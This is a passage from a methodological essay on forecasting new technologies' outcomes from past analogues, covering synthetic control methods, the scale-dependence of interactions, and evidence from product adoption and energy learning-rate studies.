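The blend uses the target's past outcomes to set φ, and a new technology has none. Some technologies may have a year or two of early data, but Pickett and colleagues show that a short record can be misleading. Suppose the target's outcome averages 1, the donors' outcomes average 0, and all of them vary randomly from year to year. With one past observation and enough donors, an analyst can probably match the target exactly by giving weight to donors that happened to have a good year. Those donors' outcomes will still average 0 in later years, so the composite will be 1 too low on average.

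Even with a long record, how well a method fits the past is a weak guide to its later error. In one of their simulated settings, the rank correlation between past misfit and later error was 0.449 for synthetic control with covariates, but only 0.04 for a related regression method. In many other settings it was close to zero or negative. They also compared nine versions of these methods. The version that fitted the past best ranked first for accuracy more often than it held any other rank, but its third most common rank was last. Kellogg and colleagues found a similar case in Andalusia, where synthetic control fitted past incomes to within $3 and then missed later incomes by $501.

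Tian tunes a method differently, by predicting each donor's outcome from the other donors and choosing the settings with the smallest error. A technology forecaster could do this too, but the result may mislead when the target is unlike any donor, as with the similar check by Ferguson and Ross. With nuclear weapons, software and a hand tool as the donors, any φ gives perfect predictions of all three outcomes, so the test can't be used to choose between settings.

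### Methods for nonlinear outcomes

Tian's method allows for nonlinear outcomes but does not estimate the shape of the relationship. It chooses weights that sum to one, some of which may be negative, to minimise

(distance from composite to target)² + a × Σ|wⱼ| × (distance from donor j to target) + b × Σwⱼ²

The second term discourages distant donors, and the third discourages large weights on a few donors. Cross-validation sets a and b. As a becomes very large, only the nearest donor keeps any weight, and as b becomes very large, all donors receive equal weight.

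The theory behind the method assumes that the attributes, measured and unmeasured, add up to a single index, and that the outcome either always rises or always falls as the index increases. This permits some interactions, because equal steps in the index can have unequal effects on the outcome. It rules out any interaction that reverses the direction of an attribute's effect, as deterrence might reverse the effect of destructive power. Tian's proof also requires the number of donors to grow much faster than the length of the record, so that the nearest donors become almost identical to the target, but there are too few past technologies for this.

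In Tian's simulations, the method had much less bias than ordinary synthetic control, but its penalty on distant donors explains little of the improvement. With 25 donors, 15 past periods and a nonlinear outcome, the average bias (multiplied by 100) fell from 1.99 to 0.92. Without that penalty, it fell to 0.94. The bias fell by about as much when the outcome was linear, from 2.17 to 0.99. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from allowing negative weights and controlling their size.

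Tian also estimated the economic effect of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Ordinary synthetic control gave Argentina 12% of the weight, while the new method gave Argentina none and gave 13% to the United States, which is more similar to Hong Kong. The two composites still followed very similar paths, perhaps because the relationship was close to linear or because errors from different donors cancelled out.

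Tree-based methods go further and estimate the relationship from data. Mühlbach and Nielsen used one to study the relocation of the US embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem, announced in December 2017. A regression tree sorts past weeks into groups by a series of tests, such as whether Iraq had more than three conflicts that week and, if so, whether Saudi Arabia had more than two. It predicts the number of conflicts in Israel and Palestine in a later week by averaging the numbers there over the past weeks in the same group. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Because the second test can depend on the result of the first, the forest can pick up interactions that nobody specified in advance. Mühlbach and Nielsen estimated that weekly conflicts rose by about 103% after the announcement.

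The interactions in that study are between the outcomes of different donors over time, and the forest estimated them from about 100 weeks of earlier data. A technology forecaster would need a different design, with one row of data for each past technology and its attributes as inputs. Such a forest could detect an interaction if the pool contained enough technologies with and without the combination of attributes. But each prediction would still be an average of past outcomes, so it could never be worse than the worst outcome on record.

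Araujo (2024), in *Synthetic controls with machine learning*, adds an earlier step in which a clustering algorithm selects donors that resemble the target. In a study of Brazil's 2017 labour reform, the algorithm chose countries such as Albania and Mauritius, which an analyst would probably not have picked. Using an algorithm makes it harder to choose donors that produce a desired answer. Araujo recommends these methods for settings with, for example, many possible donors or many measurements of each one, but a historical list of technologies usually has neither.

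More flexible weights may add little even when data are plentiful. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) estimates how much electricity customers would have used if nobody had asked them to cut back. Replacing linear weights with a neural network reduced the average squared error by 1.10% with the standard control group and by 0.49% with an augmented one. Augmenting the control group reduced the error by about 36%. The neural network's advantage was larger when there were few controls, which is encouraging for forecasters with small donor pools. But electricity use provides a long series of measurements for fitting the network, while a technology forecaster has perhaps one outcome for each donor.

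### Predicting combinations that nobody has tried

*Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar, 2023) addresses a problem closer to the objection, which is how to predict the effect of a combination of treatments on a particular patient, customer or region (a "unit") when most combinations have never been tried on any unit. With p treatments, each present or absent, there are 2ᵖ combinations, so ten treatments give each unit 1,024 possible outcomes.

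They code each treatment as −1 when absent and 1 when present. With two treatments, A and B, any set of four outcomes can then take the form

c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃AB.

For the earlier table with outcomes of 10, 15, 20 and 60, the coefficients are 26.25, 13.75, 11.25 and 8.75. The last is a quarter of the interaction, which is 35. With more treatments, every possible interaction has its own coefficient, including those among three or more treatments.

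The method makes two assumptions about these coefficients. The first, sparsity, is that only a small number, s, of each unit's coefficients are nonzero, although the analyst doesn't have to know which ones. The second is that the units are similar enough that each unit's list of coefficients is a weighted sum of the lists of a few others.

The estimation starts with donor units that have each received many different combinations. For each donor, the analyst runs a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, then uses it to predict the donor's outcome under every combination, including those the donor never received. The analyst then finds donor weights that reproduce the target unit's outcomes under the combinations the target has received. To forecast the target's outcome under a new combination, the analyst applies these weights to the donors' predicted outcomes for that combination.

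Using both assumptions greatly reduces the data required. With N units, p treatments and s non-zero coefficients, the number of observations needed grows with N × s²p under sparsity alone and with N + s²p under the combined method. For 100 units, ten treatments and five non-zero coefficients, these expressions equal 25,000 and 350. The real requirements are larger, because the formulas leave out constants and, for the combined method, a factor that depends on how varied the units are. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the combined method on people's ratings of sets of films, where it predicted better than methods that used only one assumption.

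Similar reasoning could help with some new technologies. Suppose no past technology had all three of a target's attributes, but each pair has occurred before. The outcome is 0 with none of the attributes, 1 with any one and 5 with any two. If there is no separate three-way interaction, the outcome with all three is the sum for the three pairs, minus the sum for the three single attributes, plus the outcome with none, or 15 − 3 + 0 = 12. Adding the separate effects would give only 3. A new combination can therefore still be predictable, provided that its interacting parts have appeared together before.

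Assuming sparsity can't make up for a missing pair. Suppose the forecaster knows only the first three outcomes in the table, 10, 15 and 20, and assumes that one of the four coefficients is zero. The missing outcome would be 25 if the interaction is zero, 15 if the coefficient of B is zero, 5 if the coefficient of A is zero, and −45 if the constant is zero. The true value is 60, which matches none of these because none of the coefficients is zero. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the combinations each donor has received be varied enough to determine the one the analyst wants to predict.

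They also require outcomes for the same unit under several combinations. Patients can take different drugs in turn, and film viewers can rate many sets of films, but a technology normally has one set of attributes. Nobody can observe nuclear weapons that are as cheap to copy as software. A forecaster might get around this by treating countries as the units, since each country has experienced many technologies with different attributes. But if no technology had ever been both highly destructive and cheap to copy, that combination would be missing from every country's record.

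## Whether a change of scale or an explicit causal model removes the problem

Whether two attributes interact depends on the scale of the outcome. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The increase in speed is the same in both cases, but the time saved depends on the starting speed. "Additive" therefore has no meaning until the forecaster names a scale. A defender of composites might hope to find a scale on which the effects of destructive power and cheap copying add.

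### Harm as severity times actors

Suppose that the harm from a technology equals its severity (the harm each actor can do with it) times the number of actors able to use it, and that cheap copying raises that number.

| | Severity | Able actors | Harm | Logarithm of harm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Nuclear-like donor | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 5 |
| Software-like donor | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
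| Target | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 9 |

Adding the harms of the two donors and subtracting the baseline gives 199,990, which is too low by a factor of about 5,000. The same sum in base-10 logarithms is 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which converts back to 1,000,000,000, the correct harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the two attributes interact strongly in harm units but not at all in logarithms.

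The three known outcomes do not determine which scale the forecaster should use. A formula that adds 10 times the severity to the number of actors and subtracts 10 reproduces all three exactly and predicts 199,990 for the target. Other scales give forecasts in between.

| Scale used for adding and subtracting | Forecast for the target |
|---|---|
| Harm | 199,990 |
| Square root of harm | about 396,000 |
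| Tenth root of harm | about 11 million |
| Logarithm of harm | 1 billion |

The reason for using logarithms has to come from the mechanism. Each additional actor can do the full amount of harm, so the number of actors multiplies the harm each can do.

All four forecasts give the baseline a weight of −1. An ordinary composite has no negative weights, so its forecast cannot exceed its highest donor, 100,000, on any of these scales. Logarithms help inside the convex hull, provided the forecaster also scores the attributes in logarithms. A technology with a severity of 100 and 1,000 able actors is then halfway between the two donors, and their average log harm of 5 gives its true harm, 100,000. For the original target, logarithms remove the interpolation bias but leave a large extrapolation bias.

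The logarithmic sum is also very sensitive to the harm recorded for the baseline, the least dangerous case. If the forecaster recorded that harm as 100 instead of 10, the forecast would fall from 1 billion to 100 million. The same mistake would change a sum in harm units by only 90. If the recorded harm were zero, the logarithmic sum could not be calculated, because zero has no logarithm.

### Converting a logarithmic forecast back

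Random variation causes a further problem, even when logarithms are the right scale. Curth and colleagues studied survival times whose logarithms are linear in patients' characteristics. A composite that averages the times themselves overestimates expected survival. One that averages the logarithms and converts the result back underestimates it, because averaging cancels some of the random variation, and the mean of a log-normal quantity rises with that variation. If the composite matches the attributes exactly and the natural logarithms of the outcomes have independent, normal errors with variance σ², the average forecast divided by the true mean is

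exp[σ²(Σwⱼ² − 1)/2].

With two equally weighted donors and σ = 1, the ratio is 0.78, so the forecast is 22% too low on average. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the sum of squared weights is 3 and the ratio is about 2.7, so the forecast is too high.

Curth and colleagues also tried both versions on data from 2,091 women with breast cancer in Rotterdam who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy. They selected a group with better than average prospects and predicted its survival from the remaining women. The logarithmic version did substantially worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that its underestimates may have added to a bias already in the data, that random variation may have been large, or that survival times may not have followed the logarithmic model.

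For any non-negative weights, the logarithmic composite never exceeds the ordinary one. An equal mixture of the nuclear-like donor and the baseline gives 50,005 when averaged in harm units, but 1,000 when averaged in logarithms and converted back. If composites already underestimate harm, taking logarithms of the outcome alone would therefore make the underestimate worse.

### Smoking and asbestos on two scales

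Epidemiologists have data on all four combinations of smoking and asbestos exposure, so we can predict the lung cancer risk for people with both from the other three groups. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the risk as 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 0.95% with smoking alone. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) reports figures from a different study, in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 10.2 and smoking alone by 21.7.

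| Risk with both exposures | Forecast by adding | Forecast by multiplying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanderWeele and Knol | 1.5% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Berrington de González and Cox (relative risk) | 30.9 | 221.3 | 43.1 |

Multiplying the separate effects came closer to the observed joint risk in the first study, and adding them came closer in the second. A forecaster who multiplied because of the first study would have overestimated the joint risk in the second by a factor of five. The second study is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 41.2 for the effect of asbestos alone, but its observed joint risk was still significantly below the multiplicative forecast. If the best scale can differ between two studies of the same causes, forecasters should be wary of assuming that a scale that fits one group of technologies will fit another.

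VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. The claim that destructive power and cheap copying interact is therefore almost uninformative unless it specifies a scale. Critics need to say that the attributes interact on the scale the forecaster uses, and by enough to matter.

The scale that makes a forecast simple may also differ from the one that matters for a decision. In another of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one genetic group and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. A government preparing for a new weapon needs to know the total harm, and an error of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm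 of that harm puts the total off by a factor of two. Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by choosing a scale that nobody can interpret.

Economists face the same choice of scale in difference-in-differences, a method that predicts what would have happened to a treated group without treatment by adding an untreated group's change over time to the treated group's starting point. The method uses the same arithmetic, adding two outcomes and subtracting a third. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that if the method's central assumption holds for an outcome, it will generally fail for the outcome's logarithm, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) works out when the choice of scale makes no difference, and the main practical case is random assignment to treatment. Inventors don't assign attributes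 to technologies at random, so forecasters can't count on being in that case.

### Interactions that no scale removes

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains which interactions a change of scale can remove. In its example, people's chance of recalling something falls faster in one experimental condition than in another. This alone doesn't show that the first condition speeds up forgetting, because the chance of recall need not rise in proportion to the quality of the stored information. Depending on how the two are related, that information might decline faster in the first condition, equally fast in both, or faster in the second.

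Crossover interactions are different. In these, the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other, and every scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order preserves the reversal. Deterrence could produce one, as in these invented figures for harm:

| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| A few states can use the weapon | 100 | 20 |
| Millions of people can use it | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

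Greater severity deters the few states but not everyone among the millions. No rescaling can make 20 larger than 100 or 1,000,000 smaller than 1,000. If the bottom right cell is the target, adding in harm units gives 920 and adding in logarithms gives 200. Both forecasts imply that, in the hands of millions, a more severe weapon would be safer than a less severe one, because the only donors that show the effect of severity belong to a few states.

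Berrington de González and Cox describe such reversals as relatively rare. In their medical example, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67.

A threshold can have a similar effect without any reversal. Suppose a weapon does no harm unless it is both destructive enough and cheap enough, as in the earlier example where nuclear weapons, software and a hand tool all had an outcome of 0 and the target had an outcome of 1. On any scale, adding the first two outcomes and subtracting the third gives the value for 0. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable", because they require one factor to have exactly no effect at one level of the other. If nuclear weapons and software each did slightly more harm than the hand tool,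 some scale would make the four outcomes additive, but the forecaster would have to measure those small differences accurately.

Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 interactions published in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008. Only four were clear crossovers, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline, although many of these judgements relied on graphs because the articles omitted the necessary tests. Most published interactions in that field therefore depend on the choice of scale or on an effect being exactly zero, and a small sample cannot settle either question.

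A limit on total harm breaks additivity in logarithms too. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear. In the harm example, suppose all the people and property within reach amount to 10 million units. The target's harm is then 10 million units, not 1 billion. The logarithmic forecast is 100 times too high, while the forecast in harm units is still 50 times too low. None of the donors comes near the limit, so it would not show up in their histories.

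Some other scale would fit these four cases, but not a wider set. Raising severity from 10,000 to 100,000 increases harm tenfold when there are 10 able actors, but doesn't change it when there are 100,000, because harm has already reached the limit. No scale can fit both cases, because on a scale where the attributes add up, the same increase in severity must add the same amount in each.

When each attribute has three or more levels, an interaction can be impossible to remove even if the outcome always rises with both attributes. Loftus gives this example, where the rows are levels of one factor and the columns are levels of the other:

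| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Suppose that on some scale each outcome were the sum of a row score and a column score. Since 0.70 exceeds 0.65, the high row plus the medium column must exceed the medium row plus the high column. Since 0.45 exceeds 0.35, the medium row plus the low column must exceed the low row plus the medium column. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the common terms shows that the high row plus the low column must exceed the low row plus the high column. But 0.50 is less than 0.55, so no such scale exists.

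This check, known as double cancellation, does not use the cell where both factors are high. In principle, a forecaster could find that no scale makes the factors additive before any technology combined a high destructive ceiling with very cheap copying. The pool would need otherwise similar technologies in the six cells the check uses. Passing the check would not prove that the missing cell followed the same rule.

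### Logarithms in engineering experiments

If machine settings usually multiplied each other's effects, taking logarithms would remove many interactions. In the wet-clutch experiment, Li found that taking logarithms increased the number of active two-factor interactions from 9 to 12, while the same five main effects remained active.

Taking logarithms reduced the interaction between rotation speed and oil viscosity from 47% to 27% of viscosity's main effect, as one would expect if their effects roughly multiply. It increased the interaction between speed and grooving from 30% to 43% of speed's main effect. The direction of grooving's effect still depended on speed after the transformation, so logarithms could not have removed this interaction.

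Li repeated the analysis on the logarithms of the 107 responses, out of 113, that contained only positive values. The number of active effects of all kinds fell in 13 responses, rose in 28 and stayed the same in 66. After the transformation, 54 of 539 two-factor interactions (10%) were active, compared with 11% in the original data. Taking logarithms is therefore not a general way to remove interactions in machines.

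The transformation did remove much of the tendency for interactions to be synergistic. In the original data, 83% of active two-factor interactions were synergistic, but after the transformation only 57% were, which is not significantly different from half. Among all two-factor interactions, the synergistic share fell from 64% to 50%. If the same held for technologies, additive forecasts on a log scale would still be wrong about as often, but they would err less consistently in one direction.

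The similar counts may partly reflect the narrow ranges in these experiments, over which a logarithm is almost a straight line, so taking logarithms changes little. For example, the steps from 10 to 11 to 12 are nearly equal on both scales, while those from 10 to 100,000 to 1 billion are equal only in logarithms. Experimenters may also have chosen a suitable scale before publishing their data.

### Replacing the composite with a model

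A forecaster who already knows that harm equals severity times actors has little reason to build a composite. It is simpler to estimate severity from nuclear weapons and the number of capable actors from software, and multiply them. In the example, this gives 10,000 × 100,000 = 1 billion without a baseline or negative weights. Sotos's formula for the survival of civilisation is a model of this kind.

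*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks harmful uses of AI into factors in this way, including the tactics an attack requires, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. It first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how evidence such as benchmark scores should change each factor. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the ranges the experts consider plausible and combines them into a range for the total risk.

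The main advantage of an explicit causal model is that each technology informs only the factor for which it is a good guide. Unlike a composite, the model can use the history of nuclear weapons for the size of the explosion and leave out the weapons' scarcity. It can also include a limit on total harm or a reversal caused by deterrence, which an additive composite cannot represent on any scale.

But the factors may depend on each other. As Bostrom argued, fewer people are willing to use a more destructive weapon, so a forecaster can't just reuse the share of malicious users from software. Dependence can also make the product of average rates too low. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying five such rates gives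 a 3% chance of completing the attack. The true chance is about 30%, because the skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reduces this problem by asking experts for the chance that each tactic succeeds given success at the previous one. In the example, that would raise the answer from 3% to 23%. The answer would still be too low, because someone who has succeeded at four tactics is more likely to be skilled than someone known only to have succeeded at the fourth. The paper acknowledges that its network has too few parameters to describe fully how success at one tactic relates to success at another, but says the network does capture the overall probability of a successful attack.

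Errors also compound when factors multiply. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, a product of two is typically wrong by a factor of about 26, and a product of four by a factor of 100. If all four errors went in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Averaging the logarithms of two donors equally would give a typical random error of only about a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But for the target in the harm example, that average would be 10,000 times too low even without random error.

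One response is to give less precise answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal to use broad bands for events with little historical data. The proposal combines six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood. Bands avoid false precision, but they don't make the underlying estimates more accurate.

The choice of model can matter more than errors in the factors. Multiplying severity by the number of actors reproduces the harm from the baseline and both donors exactly. The same formula capped at 10 million does too, but for the target the uncapped version predicts 1 billion and the capped version 10 million. Both fit the past outcomes equally well, so the forecaster needs independent evidence about how much there is to destroy and how quickly defences would respond. A composite does not avoid this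 choice, since averaging harms or their logarithms also assumes a particular relationship. Writing the model down makes the assumption easier for others to see and dispute.

A forecaster can also combine the two methods by using a composite to estimate a single factor. Several kinds of software might resemble the target in price, skill required and ease of distribution, and their weighted average could predict how many people would obtain a working copy. Additivity would have to hold only for the attributes that affect distribution, and the donors would not have to be destructive. The estimate would still be too high if governments restricted the target because of its destructive power, since they do not restrict ordinary software in this way.

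## What data on past technologies show about interacting attributes

Machines, genes and online experiments provide only indirect evidence of how the attributes of whole technologies combine. Marketing researchers have studied more directly how products' attributes relate to sales, and energy researchers have studied how attributes relate to costs. Few of these researchers set out to test for interactions, so whether attributes interact often has to be inferred from results published for other reasons.

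### The Bass model of adoption

Many forecasts of a new product's adoption use a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some buyers decide for themselves and others copy people who already own the product. If m people will eventually buy it and Y have done so already, the rate of new adoption is

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

where p is the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. Suppose m is 1 million, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, and the forecaster calculates one year at a time. In the first year 20,000 people buy. In the second, the remaining 980,000 people include 19,600 who buy independently and 7,840 who imitate the first buyers.

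The two coefficients, p and q, interact. If p is 0, nobody buys first, so imitators have nobody to copy and raising q changes nothing. A forecaster who averages past products therefore has to choose whether to average their coefficients or their peak times, because the results differ. When q is larger than p, adoption peaks ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. A product with p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 peaks after 11.0 years, and one with p = 0.03 and q = 0.6 peaks after 4.8 years, for an average of 7.9 years. But a product with the average coefficients, 0.02 and 0.45, would peak after 6.6 years. Even if attributes had purely additive effects on p and q, they would interact in their effect on when adoption peaks.

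### Forecasting sales by analogy

Forecasters can't estimate p and q from the sales of a product that hasn't launched, so they often borrow the values from earlier products. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this on American consumer electronics. They used values from 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They scored every product on 13 characteristics, including portability, the number of days an average earner would have to work to buy it, and whether people used it mainly for entertainment.

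They then compared several ways of choosing p and q. The nearest-neighbour methods used the one, three or five donors most similar to the target, and a regression predicted p and q from the characteristics. The table gives the average error as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales. The second column leaves out personal video recorders, for which several methods had errors above 100%.

| Source of p and q | All 21 targets | Without video recorders |
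|---|---|---|
| Target's own sales (known only afterwards) | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Best single donor (known only afterwards) | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| All 23 donors, averaged | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Five nearest donors | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on characteristics | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Three nearest donors | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Nearest donor | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| One donor chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |

Real forecasts would probably do worse, because Goodwin and colleagues took the eventual size of each market from the target's own later sales.

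The test supports averaging several donors but gives little reason to match them on attributes. The nearest donor was not significantly better than a random one, and there was no strong evidence that three or five similar donors were better than the same number of random ones. When donors were selected at random, using more than five or six also added little.

Nearest neighbours could reflect interactions because similar donors share the target's combination of attributes, whereas the regression had no interaction terms. Goodwin and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which nearest neighbours beat linear regression, and suggest that interactions may be the reason. In their own data, the five nearest donors and the regression had almost the same error. But ignoring the attributes altogether worked about as well, so this result does not show that interactions were absent. Goodwin and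 colleagues also point out that their nearest-neighbour method did not give less weight to irrelevant characteristics, which could have cancelled any benefit from the relevant ones.

The regression predicted the logarithms of p and q, so each characteristic multiplied the coefficients rather than adding to them. An entertainment product had a q about 1.8 times that of an otherwise similar product, and a product whose makers were likely to replace it within five years had a q about 0.7 times as high. Goodwin and colleagues chose this form because it fitted better, which is weak evidence that the effects multiply, since the sample had only 23 products.

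A change over time caused more of the identifiable forecast error. After allowing for the number of years of data, q was 0.485 higher on average for products launched after 1995, and the regression's forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average. Some targets also had coefficients unlike those of any donor, which causes errors whether or not attributes interact.

### Models that allow interactions

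More flexible methods have produced better forecasts. In *Pre-launch new product demand forecasting using the Bass model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) built one database of product attributes and another of adoption histories, then used six regression algorithms to predict two of the Bass coefficients before launch. Most of the six beat the conventional analogy method, and an ensemble of them did better still. Lee and colleagues illustrated the result with a forecast for 3D television.

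Something other than interactions could explain these gains. Even a purely additive regression estimates from the data how much each attribute matters, whereas someone choosing an analogy has to judge this. An ensemble can improve on its members because their errors partly cancel. To attribute the gains to interactions, a researcher would need to fit models with and without interaction terms, using the same attributes and products, and compare their errors on products not used to fit either model.

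Comparing algorithms is a poor substitute for testing directly whether attributes interact. *A Sales Forecasting Model for New-Released and Short-Term Product* ranked 12 methods for forecasting phone sales from recent sales and attributes such as price, camera resolution and processor speed. Methods based on decision trees, which can represent interactions, beat the linear methods, but neural networks, which can also represent interactions, did worse than the linear methods. The trees' advantage might also have come from nonlinear effects of single attributes.

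A recent study had some success predicting technology ownership using only main effects. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) asked American adults in 2022 to rate 65 consumer technologies. They recorded how many of these adults owned each technology in 2022, and how many people in a second survey owned it in 2025. Their main model used four attributes (usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval) and the time since launch. They tested it by predicting each technology's ownership from data on the other 64.

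| Information used | Average error in ownership (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Time since launch only | 14.4 |
| Time and attributes rated by people | 12.0 |
| Time and attributes rated by GPT-5.5 | 7.5 |
| Time and attributes rated by Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1 |

With human ratings, the attributes reduced the error by 17%. Changing who supplied the ratings made a larger difference. However, the language models rated the products in 2026, after most had visibly succeeded or failed. The models could not have seen the survey's ownership figures, but Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that general knowledge of how each product fared may have influenced the ratings. The attributes did not help predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025.

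The model's effects add in log-odds, not percentage points. An attribute that triples the odds of ownership raises it from 5% to about 14%, but from 50% to 75%. A composite that averaged ownership percentages would not capture this difference. The study is therefore evidence that a model without interaction terms can be useful on a suitable scale, but adding such terms might still have reduced the remaining error.

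### Design complexity and customization

Energy researchers often measure a technology's progress by its learning rate, the percentage by which its cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. After ten doublings, a technology with a learning rate of 21% costs 9% of what it did originally, while one with a rate of 10% still costs 35%.

Malhotra and Schmidt proposed in 2020 that two attributes, design complexity and need for customization, explain much of the difference between energy technologies. They described the idea to the journalist David Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Design complexity depends on how many components a technology has and how intricately they interact. A phone has many parts, but its owner can usually fit a bigger battery without changing the rest. Fitting longer blades to a wind turbine, by contrast, would require changes elsewhere,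 or the turbine might eventually collapse. Need for customization is how much each installation has to be adapted to its site. A solar panel is much the same everywhere, while the design of a biomass plant depends on what it burns.

Each attribute has three levels, giving nine cells. Type 1 is the single cell for simple, standardized technologies such as solar panels. Type 2 covers the three cells next to it, where complexity is medium, the need for customization is moderate, or both. Type 3 covers the other five, where at least one attribute is at its highest level. The less favourable attribute therefore determines the type. Read literally, this rule implies an interaction, because moderate customization moves a simple technology from Type 1 to Type 2 but doesn't change the type of a technology of medium complexity.

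*A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) applied the classification to 519 published learning rates. The average rate was 21% for Type 1, 12% for Type 2 and 10% for Type 3, with standard deviations of 10 or 11 percentage points. This pattern fits the typology, but two separate effects could also produce it. In the invented figures below, every cell contains the same number of technologies. The first number in each cell is the learning rate if the less favourable attribute alone determines it, and the second is the rate if the two effects add.

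| | Standardised | Moderately customised | Highly customised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 21 / 21 | 12 / 14.3 | 10 / 14.1 |
| Medium complexity | 12 / 14.3 | 12 / 7.5 | 10 / 7.3 |
| Complex | 10 / 14.1 | 10 / 7.3 | 10 / 7.2 |

Both sets average 21% for Type 1, 12% for Type 2 and 10% for Type 3, so only averages for the separate cells could distinguish them. The comparison would also have to allow for other differences between the types, such as size. Learning rates averaged 21% to 23% for the smallest devices and 8% for gigawatt-scale plants. Type 3 includes most of these plants, so size could explain part of the apparent effect of complexity.

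*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) has a similar limitation. It divides projects into "modular natives" and all others, and finds average cost overruns of 12% for modular natives and 54% for the rest. Because it classifies projects by only one attribute, it can't test whether attributes interact.

Schmidt told Roberts about a more promising candidate for an interaction, from research he had not yet published. The fastest learning seemed to require both a simple design and a fairly complex manufacturing process. A solar panel is simple, but making one takes hundreds of steps, each of which engineers can improve. A stone axe is simple to design and to make, so there is little left to improve. A nuclear power plant has a complex design, and its builders may wait years to try a change on the next plant.

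If this is right, the benefit of a simple design depends on how the product is made. But Schmidt also noted that the two kinds of complexity are not independent. Technologies with a complex design and a very simple manufacturing process hardly exist, so one of the four combinations needed to calculate the interaction is missing.

Schmidt thought the typology could still correct crude analogies. Most forecasts he had seen for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air used the 20% to 25% learning rate of solar panels, although such machines will never be small, mass-produced panels. He thought the typology might distinguish a learning rate of 10% from one of 20%, though he would not expect it to distinguish 12% from 15%. Even that much precision would be a considerable improvement, whether or not the two attributes interact.

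### Unit size and experience in power plants

The clearest sign of an interaction in the cost data comes from power plants. Larger plants are often cheaper per kilowatt, and so are plants whose builders have more experience. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (2025), Pratama, Gidden and colleagues separate these effects, which the usual learning rate combines. Leaving out effects of project size, their basic relationship is

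cost per kilowatt = C₀ × (N/N₀)^(−a) × (S/S₀)^(−b)

where N is the number of units built so far, S is the size of each unit, and C₀ is the cost at the reference values N₀ and S₀. The exponents a and b measure how strongly experience and size reduce the cost.

In one illustration, the first 1-megawatt unit costs $100 per kilowatt, and doubling either the number or the size of units cuts the cost per kilowatt by the same percentage. Building a thousand 1-megawatt units reduces the cost to $6 per kilowatt. If the first unit is 125 megawatts instead, it costs $14 per kilowatt, and building eight of them also reduces the cost to $6. Because the effects of size and experience multiply, they interact when cost is measured in dollars but add when it is measured in logarithms.

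That changes when builders enlarge the units too quickly. Pratama and colleagues describe a knowledge gap, in which the difficulties of a sudden increase in size cancel the expected savings and can even raise costs. Building a large plant may save money for engineers who have built many medium-sized ones but lose money for engineers with little experience. That would be a crossover interaction, which no rescaling of costs can remove.

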